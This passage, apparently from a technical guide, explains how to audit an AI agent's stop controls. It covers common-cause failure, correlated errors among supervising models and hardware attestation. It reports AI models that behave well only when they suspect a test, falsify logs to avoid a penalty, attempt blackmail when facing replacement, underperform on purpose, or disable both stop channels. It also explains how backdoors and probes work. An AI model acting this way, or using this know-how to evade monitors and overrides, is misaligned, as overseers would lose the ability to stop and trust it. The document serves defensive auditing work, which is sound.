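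Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had acknowledged that the programs were short and that the result might not extend to other applications, and had rejected the conclusion that multi-version programming never works.

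Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why people who work separately can still produce programs that fail together. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of θ², and

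average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true. Suppose one input in 100 is so tricky that half of all programmers get it wrong, and everyone handles the rest correctly. One program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but the real figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

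The formula also suggests that programs will fail together less often if different inputs are hard for each one. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed with different methods, and finds that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If every input that is hard for one method is easy for the other, a pair of programs can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

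Nobody should assume that channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption where the required reliability is very high. Showing that two programs rarely fail together takes as many tests as establishing the reliability of the pair directly.

### Diversity and separation

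Nuclear regulators address common-cause failure mainly through diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways, and separation, which means keeping the channels apart so that one event can't reach both. In July 1983 the NRC sent every US reactor operator a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the letter required operators of Westinghouse reactors like Salem's, and of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip coil as well.

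The original coil opens a breaker when it loses voltage, and the shunt coil does so when it receives voltage. A dead battery would disable the shunt coil, so it is the worse design by itself, but it is valuable as a second mechanism because a worn latch in the original one doesn't affect it. The NRC also required operators to test the two mechanisms independently.

Both coils still act on the same breaker, so neither will help if it jams. The NRC therefore also considered requiring a different type of breaker, and told Senator Biden that this would have made the manual trip at Salem unnecessary. But a different type may also be unreliable. According to the NRC, problems emerged after Salem with another Westinghouse breaker at the McGuire plant and with a General Electric model at San Onofre.

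A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed why safety systems need to be physically separated. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those of several safety systems. Because these cables ran close together, one fire could disable the systems however different they were. US rules also require a reactor's protection system to be separate from the system that controls its daily operation, so that a fault in the control system leaves enough protection in place. The corresponding rule for the AI cluster would separate the stop controller from everything the agent uses to do its work.

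Channels A and B are already diverse, since one removes permissions and the other removes power. An auditor will more often find trouble in the things they share, such as the management network. Diversity also has drawbacks, because two kinds of equipment need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of expertise, and engineers make more mistakes with equipment they seldom handle.

### When language models make the same mistakes

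Some companies use one AI model to supervise another, or several models to check each other. The benefit depends on how often a supervisor misses the same things as the model it supervises or the other supervisors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If a company replaces its supervisors with better models, the new models' remaining mistakes may therefore be more alike.

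Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, reached the same conclusion about capable models using a different measure of similarity, and studied how models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, marking a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A supervisor that shared the agent's misconception would approve the agent's mistake for the same reason.

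Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so letting any one supervisor stop the agent is better than waiting for a majority, although it also stops the agent unnecessarily more often. All 15 models were wrong on about one question in 62. If each had independently been wrong a third of the time, all of them would have been wrong on one question in 14 million.

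These studies tested models' knowledge, not their ability to supervise an agent. They also don't provide a beta factor, because they measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since models that are right when the key is wrong will appear to share a mistake. Still, the results are a strong reason not to multiply two supervisors' miss rates together.

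An auditor can measure how often two supervisors fail together by showing both the same set of dangerous actions. Suppose each misses 10% of them. If the misses were independent, 1% of the actions would get past both. If 4% actually do, the second supervisor has reduced the misses by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. The result applies only to the kinds of action in the set, and the auditor has to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

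The same caution applies to software that models write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with multiple versions. If one model writes the software for both channels, the same mistake could appear in both.

Lu proposes a pattern called diverse supervisors, in which several people or AI systems assess an agent's proposed action before it goes ahead. One might check whether the action is within the agent's permissions while another considers its effects on other systems, or they might examine the same concern using different models, evidence or methods. They can form their assessments separately before comparing them. Lu warns that agreement between them doesn't establish safety, because they may rely on the same incorrect information or overlook the same risk.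 If an action could affect real systems outside the test, the design has to specify when to stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

Giving supervisors different evidence may matter more than using different models. Two models from different companies will both be misled by a wrong account of the agent's work if that account, written by the agent, is all they read. A supervisor that reads the databases' logs can notice that they don't match the account.

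### The agent as a common cause

The beta factor describes causes such as corrosion, power cuts and programming mistakes, which don't depend on whether anyone is about to need the override. The override's average chance of being broken over the year is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that it will be broken when someone needs it.

With an AI agent, the demand for a stop and the failure to stop can have the same cause. An agent that pursues its task in a way that makes a stop necessary may also treat the stop controller as an obstacle. If it can affect both channels, it can defeat both at once, and it is more likely to do so when someone needs to stop it. At Salem, by contrast, the worn latches had nothing to do with the low water level that made a shutdown necessary.

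Suppose the company calculates a PFD of 0.00096 for its two channels, but in 2% of real demands the agent has disabled both. The override then fails on about 2.1% of demands, 22 times more often than calculated. There is no good way to estimate that 2%, because there are no service records from a fleet of identical agents from which to count such events, and the figure could change with every new model or permission. Raising β from 10% to 20% as a precaution would still treat the agent as a passive cause of failure, such as rust.

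Using diverse channels doesn't protect against an agent that can influence both of them, even if they have almost no faults in common, as with a contactor and an identity service. Adding a third channel that the agent can also influence wouldn't help. The auditor should enter "agent can affect both channels" in the fault tree as its own minimal cut set, without a probability, and ask the company to show that the design rules it out.

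Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor is that nobody can tamper with it. Lu applies this condition to every agent in a test environment, including those that help run the test, because a helpful role is no reason to trust an agent. Lu also lists misconfigured network boundaries and weak authentication among the failures in recent AI testing incidents. Either could expose several safeguards at once.

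Only one channel needs to be completely out of the agent's reach, provided that channel can bring the system to the safe state by itself. The company may therefore do better to make channel B very simple and isolated than to add protections to both channels. For example, a stop button wired directly into the contactor's coil circuit needs no network, password or program. The auditor still has to check whether the agent has indirect influence, such as by helping to write the stop controller's software or supplying the only information people use to decide whether to stop the agent.

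### What to inspect

An auditor can look for shared causes by tracing each channel from the person who orders the stop through to the safe state, and listing everything the channel depends on. Anything that appears on more than one list needs an explanation.

| Shared item | What could go wrong | What the auditor should inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One failure leaves both channels unable to act | The supply to every part of each channel, including its backup |
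| Network | Commands to both channels pass through one device | The actual cables and settings, as well as the diagram |
| Credentials | One account or signing key can change both channels | Every person and program that holds it, including any agent |
| Code | Both channels contain the same faulty component | Lists of software components, and the dates on which each channel receives updates |
| Staff | One team makes the same mistake on both channels | Maintenance records showing who worked on each channel, and when |
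| Suppliers | One manufacturer, cloud provider or model developer lets both channels down | Who made the parts inside each product, since two brands may use the same ones |
| Specification | Both channels correctly follow the same wrong instruction | Cases that people outside the design team have invented to find gaps in it |

Channels can share some components without harm if the design is fail-safe. If both channels depend on one power supply and losing it stops the agent, the worst result is a spurious trip. The auditor can confirm this by disconnecting each shared component in turn.

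The company can also reduce the risk from items it can't duplicate. It can update the two channels a week apart and run a drill in between, so that a bad update disables only one. It can assign different people to maintain each channel. When one channel fails a test, engineers can look for the same fault in the other before they repair anything. This check might have prevented the events at Salem.

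The specification is the hardest item to separate, because both channels have to agree on when the agent must stop. Knight and Leveson's specification had already been corrected in an earlier experiment, and their programmers still made the same mistakes. The channels may also rely on the same person to notice that the agent has gone beyond its task, and that person's mistakes can affect both channels even if everything else is separate. If the company can't show that its two channels are separate, the auditor can count them as one.

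## Why a model's obedience cannot be read from its behaviour

A company that can't show that its two channels are separate may point to another safeguard, which is that it trained the agent to halt whenever someone tells it to. The agent has probably halted in every test. But an auditor who counts those tests as evidence for the trained-in override is predicting the agent's behaviour everywhere else from its behaviour in tests, and that prediction can fail if the agent can tell when it is being tested.

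### Two models with one audit record

Imagine two models. The reliable model halts at every stop order. The conditional model halts whenever it may be under test, and otherwise carries on until it has finished its task. The argument against relying on tests has four premises:

1. The reliable model obeys every stop order in an audit, because it obeys every stop order.
2. The conditional model recognises every audit as a possible test, so it obeys every stop order there too.
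3. The two models therefore leave identical audit records.
4. A record that is equally likely from either model gives no reason to believe in one over the other.

It follows that the record can't shift an auditor's belief between the two models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses this in numbers:

odds after the audit = odds before × likelihood ratio

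The likelihood ratio is the chance of the record if the model is reliable, divided by the chance of the same record if it is conditional. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the model is reliable, and the model then obeys all 1,000 stop orders. A reliable model and a conditional one would both be certain to produce this record, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1, as they would after another 10,000 such tests.

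The test record also doesn't make the agent less likely to be reliable. The agent may well be reliable, but the auditor needs evidence for this from outside the record, such as how the company trained it. The earlier calculation of how many clean tests support a given failure rate doesn't apply, because it depends on the override responding to a test as it would to a real demand.

### A model that recognises only some tests

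The second premise is the doubtful one. Suppose the conditional model mistakes one test in ten for real use, and disobeys when it does. It then has a 0.9 probability of passing a single test, and a 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, probability of passing 20 independent tests. Passing all 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.12, or roughly 8, which raises the auditor's odds from 19 to 1 to about 156 to 1. Passing a hundred would practically rule out such a conditional model.

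Imperfect recognition therefore restores much of the value of testing, but only if the tests are unrelated. If all 20 come from one template, the model may recognise either all of them or none, and 20 passes then provide about as much evidence as one. The conditional model may also ignore only some stop orders. If it ignores one in 1,000 when it believes the situation is real, it passes each test with probability 0.9999, and 20 clean tests give a ratio of 1.002.

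### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. Researchers often measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported such measurements from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same training run in more detail. One stage, before any safety training, rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. Over that stage, the model wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples in which it wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%.

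The increase was a by-product of training for ability, since OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests at that stage. The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't just calling everything an alignment test.

Later figures vary from model to model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports this kind of awareness in 14% of GPT-5's samples. The news site Forkast reports 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned tests much more often than Sol, according to the AI publication Transformer. The rate can also change during the training of a single model. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the rate in the open model OLMo 3 was about 1% during initial training, rose when the developers trained the model on worked examples, fell sharply when they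 trained it on preferred answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning.

All these figures are based only on what a model writes down. A fall may mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of them, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a model that researchers trained to keep such remarks out of its reasoning. The trained model could still infer from cues in the prompt that it was being tested, about as well as the original model could.

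In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly, in several ways, which kind each was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

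A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many mistakes, but a conditional model only needs to avoid mistaking tests for real use. It can obey whenever it is in doubt and disobey only in the situations that look least like tests. Suppose its scores for how much a situation looks like a test follow bell curves of the same width for tests and for real use. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 could then pass 99% of tests and still disobey in 28% of real use. With an AUROC of 0.76, it could disobey in 9%. An auditor would need about 300 unrelated tests for a 95% chance of catching either model at least once. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but even a mediocre ability to recognise tests is enough to make most audits uninformative.

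### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. The evidence on this is mixed.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and less common when they inserted such passages. Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers both results consistent with a model behaving better because it thinks it is being tested, though he says that questions about causation remain.

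Other results suggest that awareness of being tested has little effect on behaviour. o3's rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but showed no significant net change during the stage of training in which its awareness rose tenfold. Samples in which GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test contained less covert misbehaviour overall, but Apollo Research traced the link to differences between test scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study of open models by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers. Some models seem to act on their suspicions in some situations, but nobody can yet predict which models will do so or when.

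One of the o3 tests checks whether the model, when recording measurements that exceed a permitted limit, falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. Late in the ability training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations, even though its researchers had the model and versions of it from throughout training. An outside auditor who saw only the released model's good behaviour would have much less evidence.

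Because GPT-6 Astra so often recognised that Apollo was testing it, Apollo similarly concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer quotes it. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

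### Exceptions that someone plants on purpose

Training could produce a conditional model without anyone intending it. A dishonest developer or an intruder could also plant a hidden condition that changes what the model does, which security researchers call a backdoor. For example, an agent might obey every stop order except when a recent message contains a pattern that only the attacker knows how to produce.

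*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found with any realistic amount of computing. The results concern classifiers trained by someone the customer can't trust. An attacker who has the backdoor's secret key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer.

| What the auditor can do | Which classifiers | What the auditor cannot do without the key | What the proof assumes |
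|---|---|---|---|
| Put questions to both the original and the backdoored version | Any | Find a single input on which the two versions differ | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Read the whole model and its training data | Those from two simple training methods | Tell whether the classifier has a backdoor | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, such as some problems about lattices |

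The backdoored classifier in the first row can pass an audit without recognising it, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor are so rare that no feasible series of tests would include one. In the second row, the attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

These results prove that backdoors of this kind can exist. They don't show that ordinary training produces them by accident, and the second result hasn't been extended to large language models. An auditor who trusts the developer's honesty but not its competence can worry less about such backdoors.

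Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, no hidden condition can be both easy to install and infeasible to reconstruct. The training procedure has to learn the condition from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, were consistent with the proof.

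Kaneko's result helps most after an incident, when investigators have examples of what triggered the model's behaviour. An auditor who arrives before any incident has no such examples. Kaneko also excludes backdoors written directly into the model's parameters or installed through the random numbers used in training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result.

### Where behavioural tests do suffice

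Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the indistinguishability argument to argue that behavioural tests can't verify any such claim of absence, however well they are run, because a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model without it. They also recount a simulation in which a model attempted blackmail after learning it would be replaced, so auditors have reason to worry that a model might resist being stopped.

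The claim that behavioural tests cannot verify a model's obedience is strictly true only if the model recognises every test. If a model failed to recognise a tenth of the tests and disobeyed in each of those, a varied set of 100 tests would give strong evidence of its disobedience. But the auditor doesn't know how many tests the model fails to recognise or how selectively it would disobey, and the strength of the evidence depends on both. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release. That is a fair condition, and the measurements of evaluation awareness don't suggest that anyone has met it.

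They accept behavioural tests for several other kinds of claim, including limits on bias, robustness to specified inputs, and the presence of a capability. If the company claims that the agent can recognise a stop order in twelve languages, the auditor can give it a stop order in each. Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder, because the model may deliberately underperform.

If an agent ignores a stop order even once in an audit, the claim that it always obeys is false, whatever the agent believed at the time. Many failures will have innocent causes, such as an order buried in a long document or one that the agent mistakes for part of its task. The agent has no reason to hide these failures, so ordinary testing finds them. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from behavioural tests by looking for failures and reporting each one, without treating a clean record as proof that the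 agent is disposed to obey.

### Stop orders in the middle of real work

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and reduced emissions only then. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions the scandal among its reasons for monitoring AI systems after release.

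The equivalent for the agent is to issue real stop orders at random moments in its normal work. A random number generator picks the times, the order arrives by the usual route, and the work actually stops, so there is no artificial scenario to recognise. A model that halts whenever it may be under test would now have to halt every time, which is the behaviour the company wants. The likelihood ratio is no longer fixed at 1, and a long clean record again supports a claim about how often the agent ignores ordinary stop orders.

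An agent that obeys an order to pause a half-written report may not obey one that means its permanent replacement, or one that comes while it is doing something it has concealed. Tests of these cases are hard to make convincing. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's own work with a coding agent to separate suspicion of being tested that comes from the test environment from suspicion that comes from the task itself. Better engineering can make the environment look real, but suspicion about the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A company can't make such a test fully realistic without giving the agent the dangerous powers the company is worried about.

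Random orders also have to reach every setting in which the agent works. OpenAI notes that a model whose good behaviour depends on its belief about monitoring may misbehave where it thinks nobody is watching, such as where privacy rules make logging less likely. If the random orders never reach those settings, the record will contain no evidence of how the agent responds to orders there. The agent also must not be able to read the schedule of orders.

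### Reading the model's internals

If a reliable and a conditional model behave identically in an audit, any difference between them is internal. Networks of this size are too large for formal verification tools, but researchers can look for signs of particular thoughts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Each layer produces thousands of activations for each piece of text.

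A linear probe is the simplest instrument for this. To build one that detects deception, researchers would:

1. Collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, and label them.
2. Run the model on each example and record its activations at one chosen layer.
3. Give each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones.
4. Set a threshold, for instance one that only 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed.
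5. Apply the weights and the threshold to new examples that played no part in the fitting, and count the mistakes.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They fitted the probes on simple material, such as statements the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic situations, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

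If those rates held for the company's agent, a probe could give the auditor evidence that the agent's behaviour can't. An honest response would pass the probe 99% of the time and a deceptive one at most 5%, so a single pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raise the auditor's odds from 19 to 1 to about 376 to 1. More readings wouldn't keep multiplying the odds, because whatever caused the probe to miss a deceptive response once would probably cause it to miss again.

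But the probe may have no deception to detect, because a conditional model that halts during a test and reports that it has halted is telling the truth. The auditor needs to know whether it halted because it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models represent the distinction internally, but not that their obedience depends on it.

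A more direct approach would be to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then repeat the stop order. If the agent ignores it, the auditor has found a conditional model. If it still halts, that is encouraging, but the suppression may not have worked. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), such interventions can change how often a model mentions tests while the part relevant to safety changes differently or not at all.

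Probes also don't transfer easily. Each weight applies to one activation in one model, and another model's activations will differ in number and meaning. Researchers therefore have to fit a new probe for each model, and further training of the same model can make an old probe outdated. A probe can also fail on new data because it learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in its examples, such as an instruction to play a role. High accuracy on insider trading is then weak evidence that the probe would work on stop orders. To fit a probe for disobedience, the auditor would need examples of the agent ignoring orders for its own reasons, which the audit has failed to find. The auditor could easily produce examples by telling the agent to disobey, but the agent's activations may be different when it disobeys for its own reasons.

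OpenAI warns that training a model against probes may teach it to avoid detection, which would make the probes unreliable. An auditor should therefore withhold the probe's examples from the developer and ask whether anyone has used similar probes in training.

Searches by people with full access are a broader form of inspection. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither the model's internals nor its training data, failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite the result in favour of tools that read a model's internals, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed. It also involved only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so auditors can't use it to estimate how often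 a search that finds nothing has missed something.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that inspection isn't yet mature enough to close the gap, and propose a voluntary trial. A developer would support a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons" with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that identifies which components the refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all of this in sealed hardware. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, a figure they take from the results on Llama. They think much of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for those with more than 405 billion.

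The trial would be worth running, but a conditional model could pass it. Such a model would have a real halting mechanism that appeared during safety training, and an exception that none of the evidence covers. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. An auditor could already narrow its own claims by certifying that the agent has a halting mechanism without certifying that it has no exceptions.

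### Relying on the external override, and where it runs out

For the company's stop controller, any strong claim that the agent will stop should rest on channels A and B. The contactor in channel B can't perform better during a drill, so as long as the agent can't influence the channel, the auditor doesn't need to know what the agent would prefer. The trained-in override is still worth having, because an agent that usually halts when told to will place fewer demands on the equipment, but the auditor gives the override no credit when calculating the probability of failure on demand.

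Seth and Sankarapu object to treating external control as a substitute for knowledge about the model. They point out that external control limits risk only while it keeps working, and that some laws require answers about the model itself. They are right, and a developer can't give those answers by pointing to a contactor. But whether the agent will stop is a question about the whole system, including its external controls.

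A more serious limit of external overrides is that they may not catch harm done by words. They work best with conditions that a simple device can check, such as whether a permission has expired or how much data has left the network. If the agent advises an engineer to skip an inspection, or gives a doctor a plausible but wrong dose, it has used only its permitted output, and no permission or power reading distinguishes this advice from good advice. Channel B can still silence the agent when ordered to, but someone must first notice that the advice is bad, and by then the engineer may have followed it.

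### What evidence a separate classifier allows

The usual safeguard against harmful text is a separate classifier that scores each passage of the agent's output. Nobody can prove that the classifier catches everything, but its job is much narrower than the agent's, so an auditor can learn more from testing it than from testing the agent. The auditor can run it on stored passages as often as necessary, and can insert dangerous samples into live traffic at random and remove them before they reach anyone. Unlike a random stop order, these tests take almost no resources and don't interrupt the agent's work.

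If the classifier misses 20 of 1,000 dangerous samples, the best estimate of its miss rate is 2%, and the true rate for similar material plausibly lies between 1.2% and 3.1%. This is an ordinary statistical estimate that another auditor can replicate. The auditor should describe the samples, since a classifier that catches 98% of dangerous chemistry in English may catch far less in another language or in code. The auditor should also measure false alarms on normal traffic, because staff who see too many will stop reading the alerts.

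The 2% miss rate doesn't apply to anyone who is trying to get past the classifier. A user or an agent that can try 50 wordings, each with an independent 2% chance of slipping through, will succeed at least once 64% of the time. Someone who learns from each attempt will do better. The auditor therefore needs a second miss rate, measured by people who deliberately search for misses, and should check whether the system locks out users and agents after repeated flags.

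Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs apply directly here, since they concern classifiers. If the company doesn't trust the supplier that trained the classifier, no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a backdoor only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. They also discuss checking that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure, with random numbers it didn't choose. This check suits a supplier that only rents out computing power, but it is much harder when the supplier also designs the training.

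Companies sometimes use a general-purpose language model as the classifier, which brings back part of the original problem, because such a model may recognise an auditor's samples as a test and behave differently. Here the auditor can measure the effect by comparing the model's miss rate on invented samples with its miss rate on dangerous passages from past incidents. A small classifier that only labels text is less able to change its behaviour under test, which is a reason to prefer one even if it is slightly less accurate.

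## Checking that the override examined is the one running

An auditor can check the gate's proof, watch the stop controller pass 300 drills and measure the classifier's miss rate, and still not know what is running on the live cluster. The company may have installed a newer version since then, compiled the code with an extra component, or changed a timeout after the auditor left. Usually none of this has happened, but the auditor needs a way to check without relying on the company's word.

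Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. They cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They note that in aerospace, evidence has to come from the same level as the fault, so a fault that arises only in the deployed system calls for a test of that system.

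### From reviewed source to running program

Engineers use a chain of checks, most of which rely on hashes, to confirm that the running program came from the reviewed code. A hash is a short string that a mathematical function calculates from a file of any length. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can in practice find another text that produces the same string.

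The chain starts with the source code, the text that programmers write. The auditor records the hash of the exact version that passed review.

A compiler then turns the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the controller runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler adds details such as the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor compiles the controller's code on a separate computer and compares the hash of the result with that of the company's binary. If they match, nobody added anything to the company's binary during compilation, provided the compiler is sound. A tampered compiler would add the same hidden code on both computers, so the auditor should obtain the compiler independently.

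In 2020, intruders exploited this step at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. They altered the code while the company's computers were compiling it, so the stored source code was unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the compiled software and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers.

A digital signature lets the controller refuse any binary that the company hasn't approved. A genuine signature shows who approved a file but doesn't show that its contents are safe, as SolarWinds customers found. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the controller should refuse to return to earlier versions.

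The next check, measured start-up, records what the machine actually loads. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before starting it, and sends that hash to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

No command can set the value directly, and only a restart clears it. A malicious program that loads late can't remove its own entry, because the program before it has already recorded the hash. No earlier program measures the first one, so manufacturers store it in memory that is hard to alter.

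### One attestation exchange

Remote attestation lets the auditor read that value from a distance. Suppose the auditor has visited the stop controller once and noted the public key of its security chip. The chip signs statements with the matching private key, which never leaves it. The auditor has also compiled the reviewed source and worked out which hashes a normal start should produce. The exchange then goes as follows:

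1. The auditor generates a long random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the controller.
2. The controller passes the challenge to the chip, which signs it together with the value from the latest start-up.
3. The controller returns the signed statement, along with a list of the programs it loaded and their hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the public key noted on the visit, and checks that the statement contains this challenge. A recording of last month's answer would contain a different number.
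5. The auditor recalculates the chip's value from the list, which shows whether the list is complete, and compares each hash with the expected one.

If everything matches, the machine containing that chip loaded the reviewed software when it last started. If a program differs, the list shows which one. The cause will often be innocent, such as a routine firmware update.

Without the visit, a company could connect an altered controller to the gate and forward the auditor's challenges to an unaltered one elsewhere. Someone could still move the cables after the visit. The company can make this harder by having the same chip sign the agent's renewals only while the chip's value matches the reviewed software. An altered controller on that machine then can't renew the agent's permission, and the agent loses access within 60 seconds. This adds another source of false stops, because an unplanned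 firmware update would also halt the agent.

Measurement at start-up doesn't cover later changes. If an engineer lengthens the timeout on the running controller, next week's attestation will still match. The company can keep such settings in a file that the controller measures and reads only when it starts, so that any change needs a restart to take effect and alters the measured value. Other settings, such as the grace period on the databases or the routes through the network, are on other machines, so the auditor has to read the live values and then test them.

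### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that the code is correct. Formal proof is used for that. The faulty gate that reopened when a renewal arrived after a stop order would have passed every attestation. An intruder can also exploit a bug to change the program's behaviour in memory without changing the recorded hashes.

Attestation also can't rule out other ways around the override. An unrecorded credential or a copy of the agent on a rented server doesn't change the hashes of the controller's software.

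The auditor also has to trust the hardware maker, which certifies the chips' keys. Anyone who extracts a private key can sign a false statement about any software. Research in 2025 and 2026 has made this a practical concern for the secure areas of server processors, which protect programs from the rest of the machine and attest to them in a similar way. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing under $1,000 between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and secrets from AMD's equivalent. Other teams published similar attacks on an older type of memory around the same time. The manufacturers replied that their products aren't meant to resist this kind of physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described a flaw in AMD processors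 that let whoever controlled the host machine interfere with a protected program without adding a device. AMD has patched the flaw.

These attacks broke particular products, and most require control of the machine, which the company being audited has. Attestation is therefore good evidence that an outside intruder or an honest mistake hasn't changed the override, but weaker evidence that a dishonest company hasn't.

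### Inspecting only what the AI must not control

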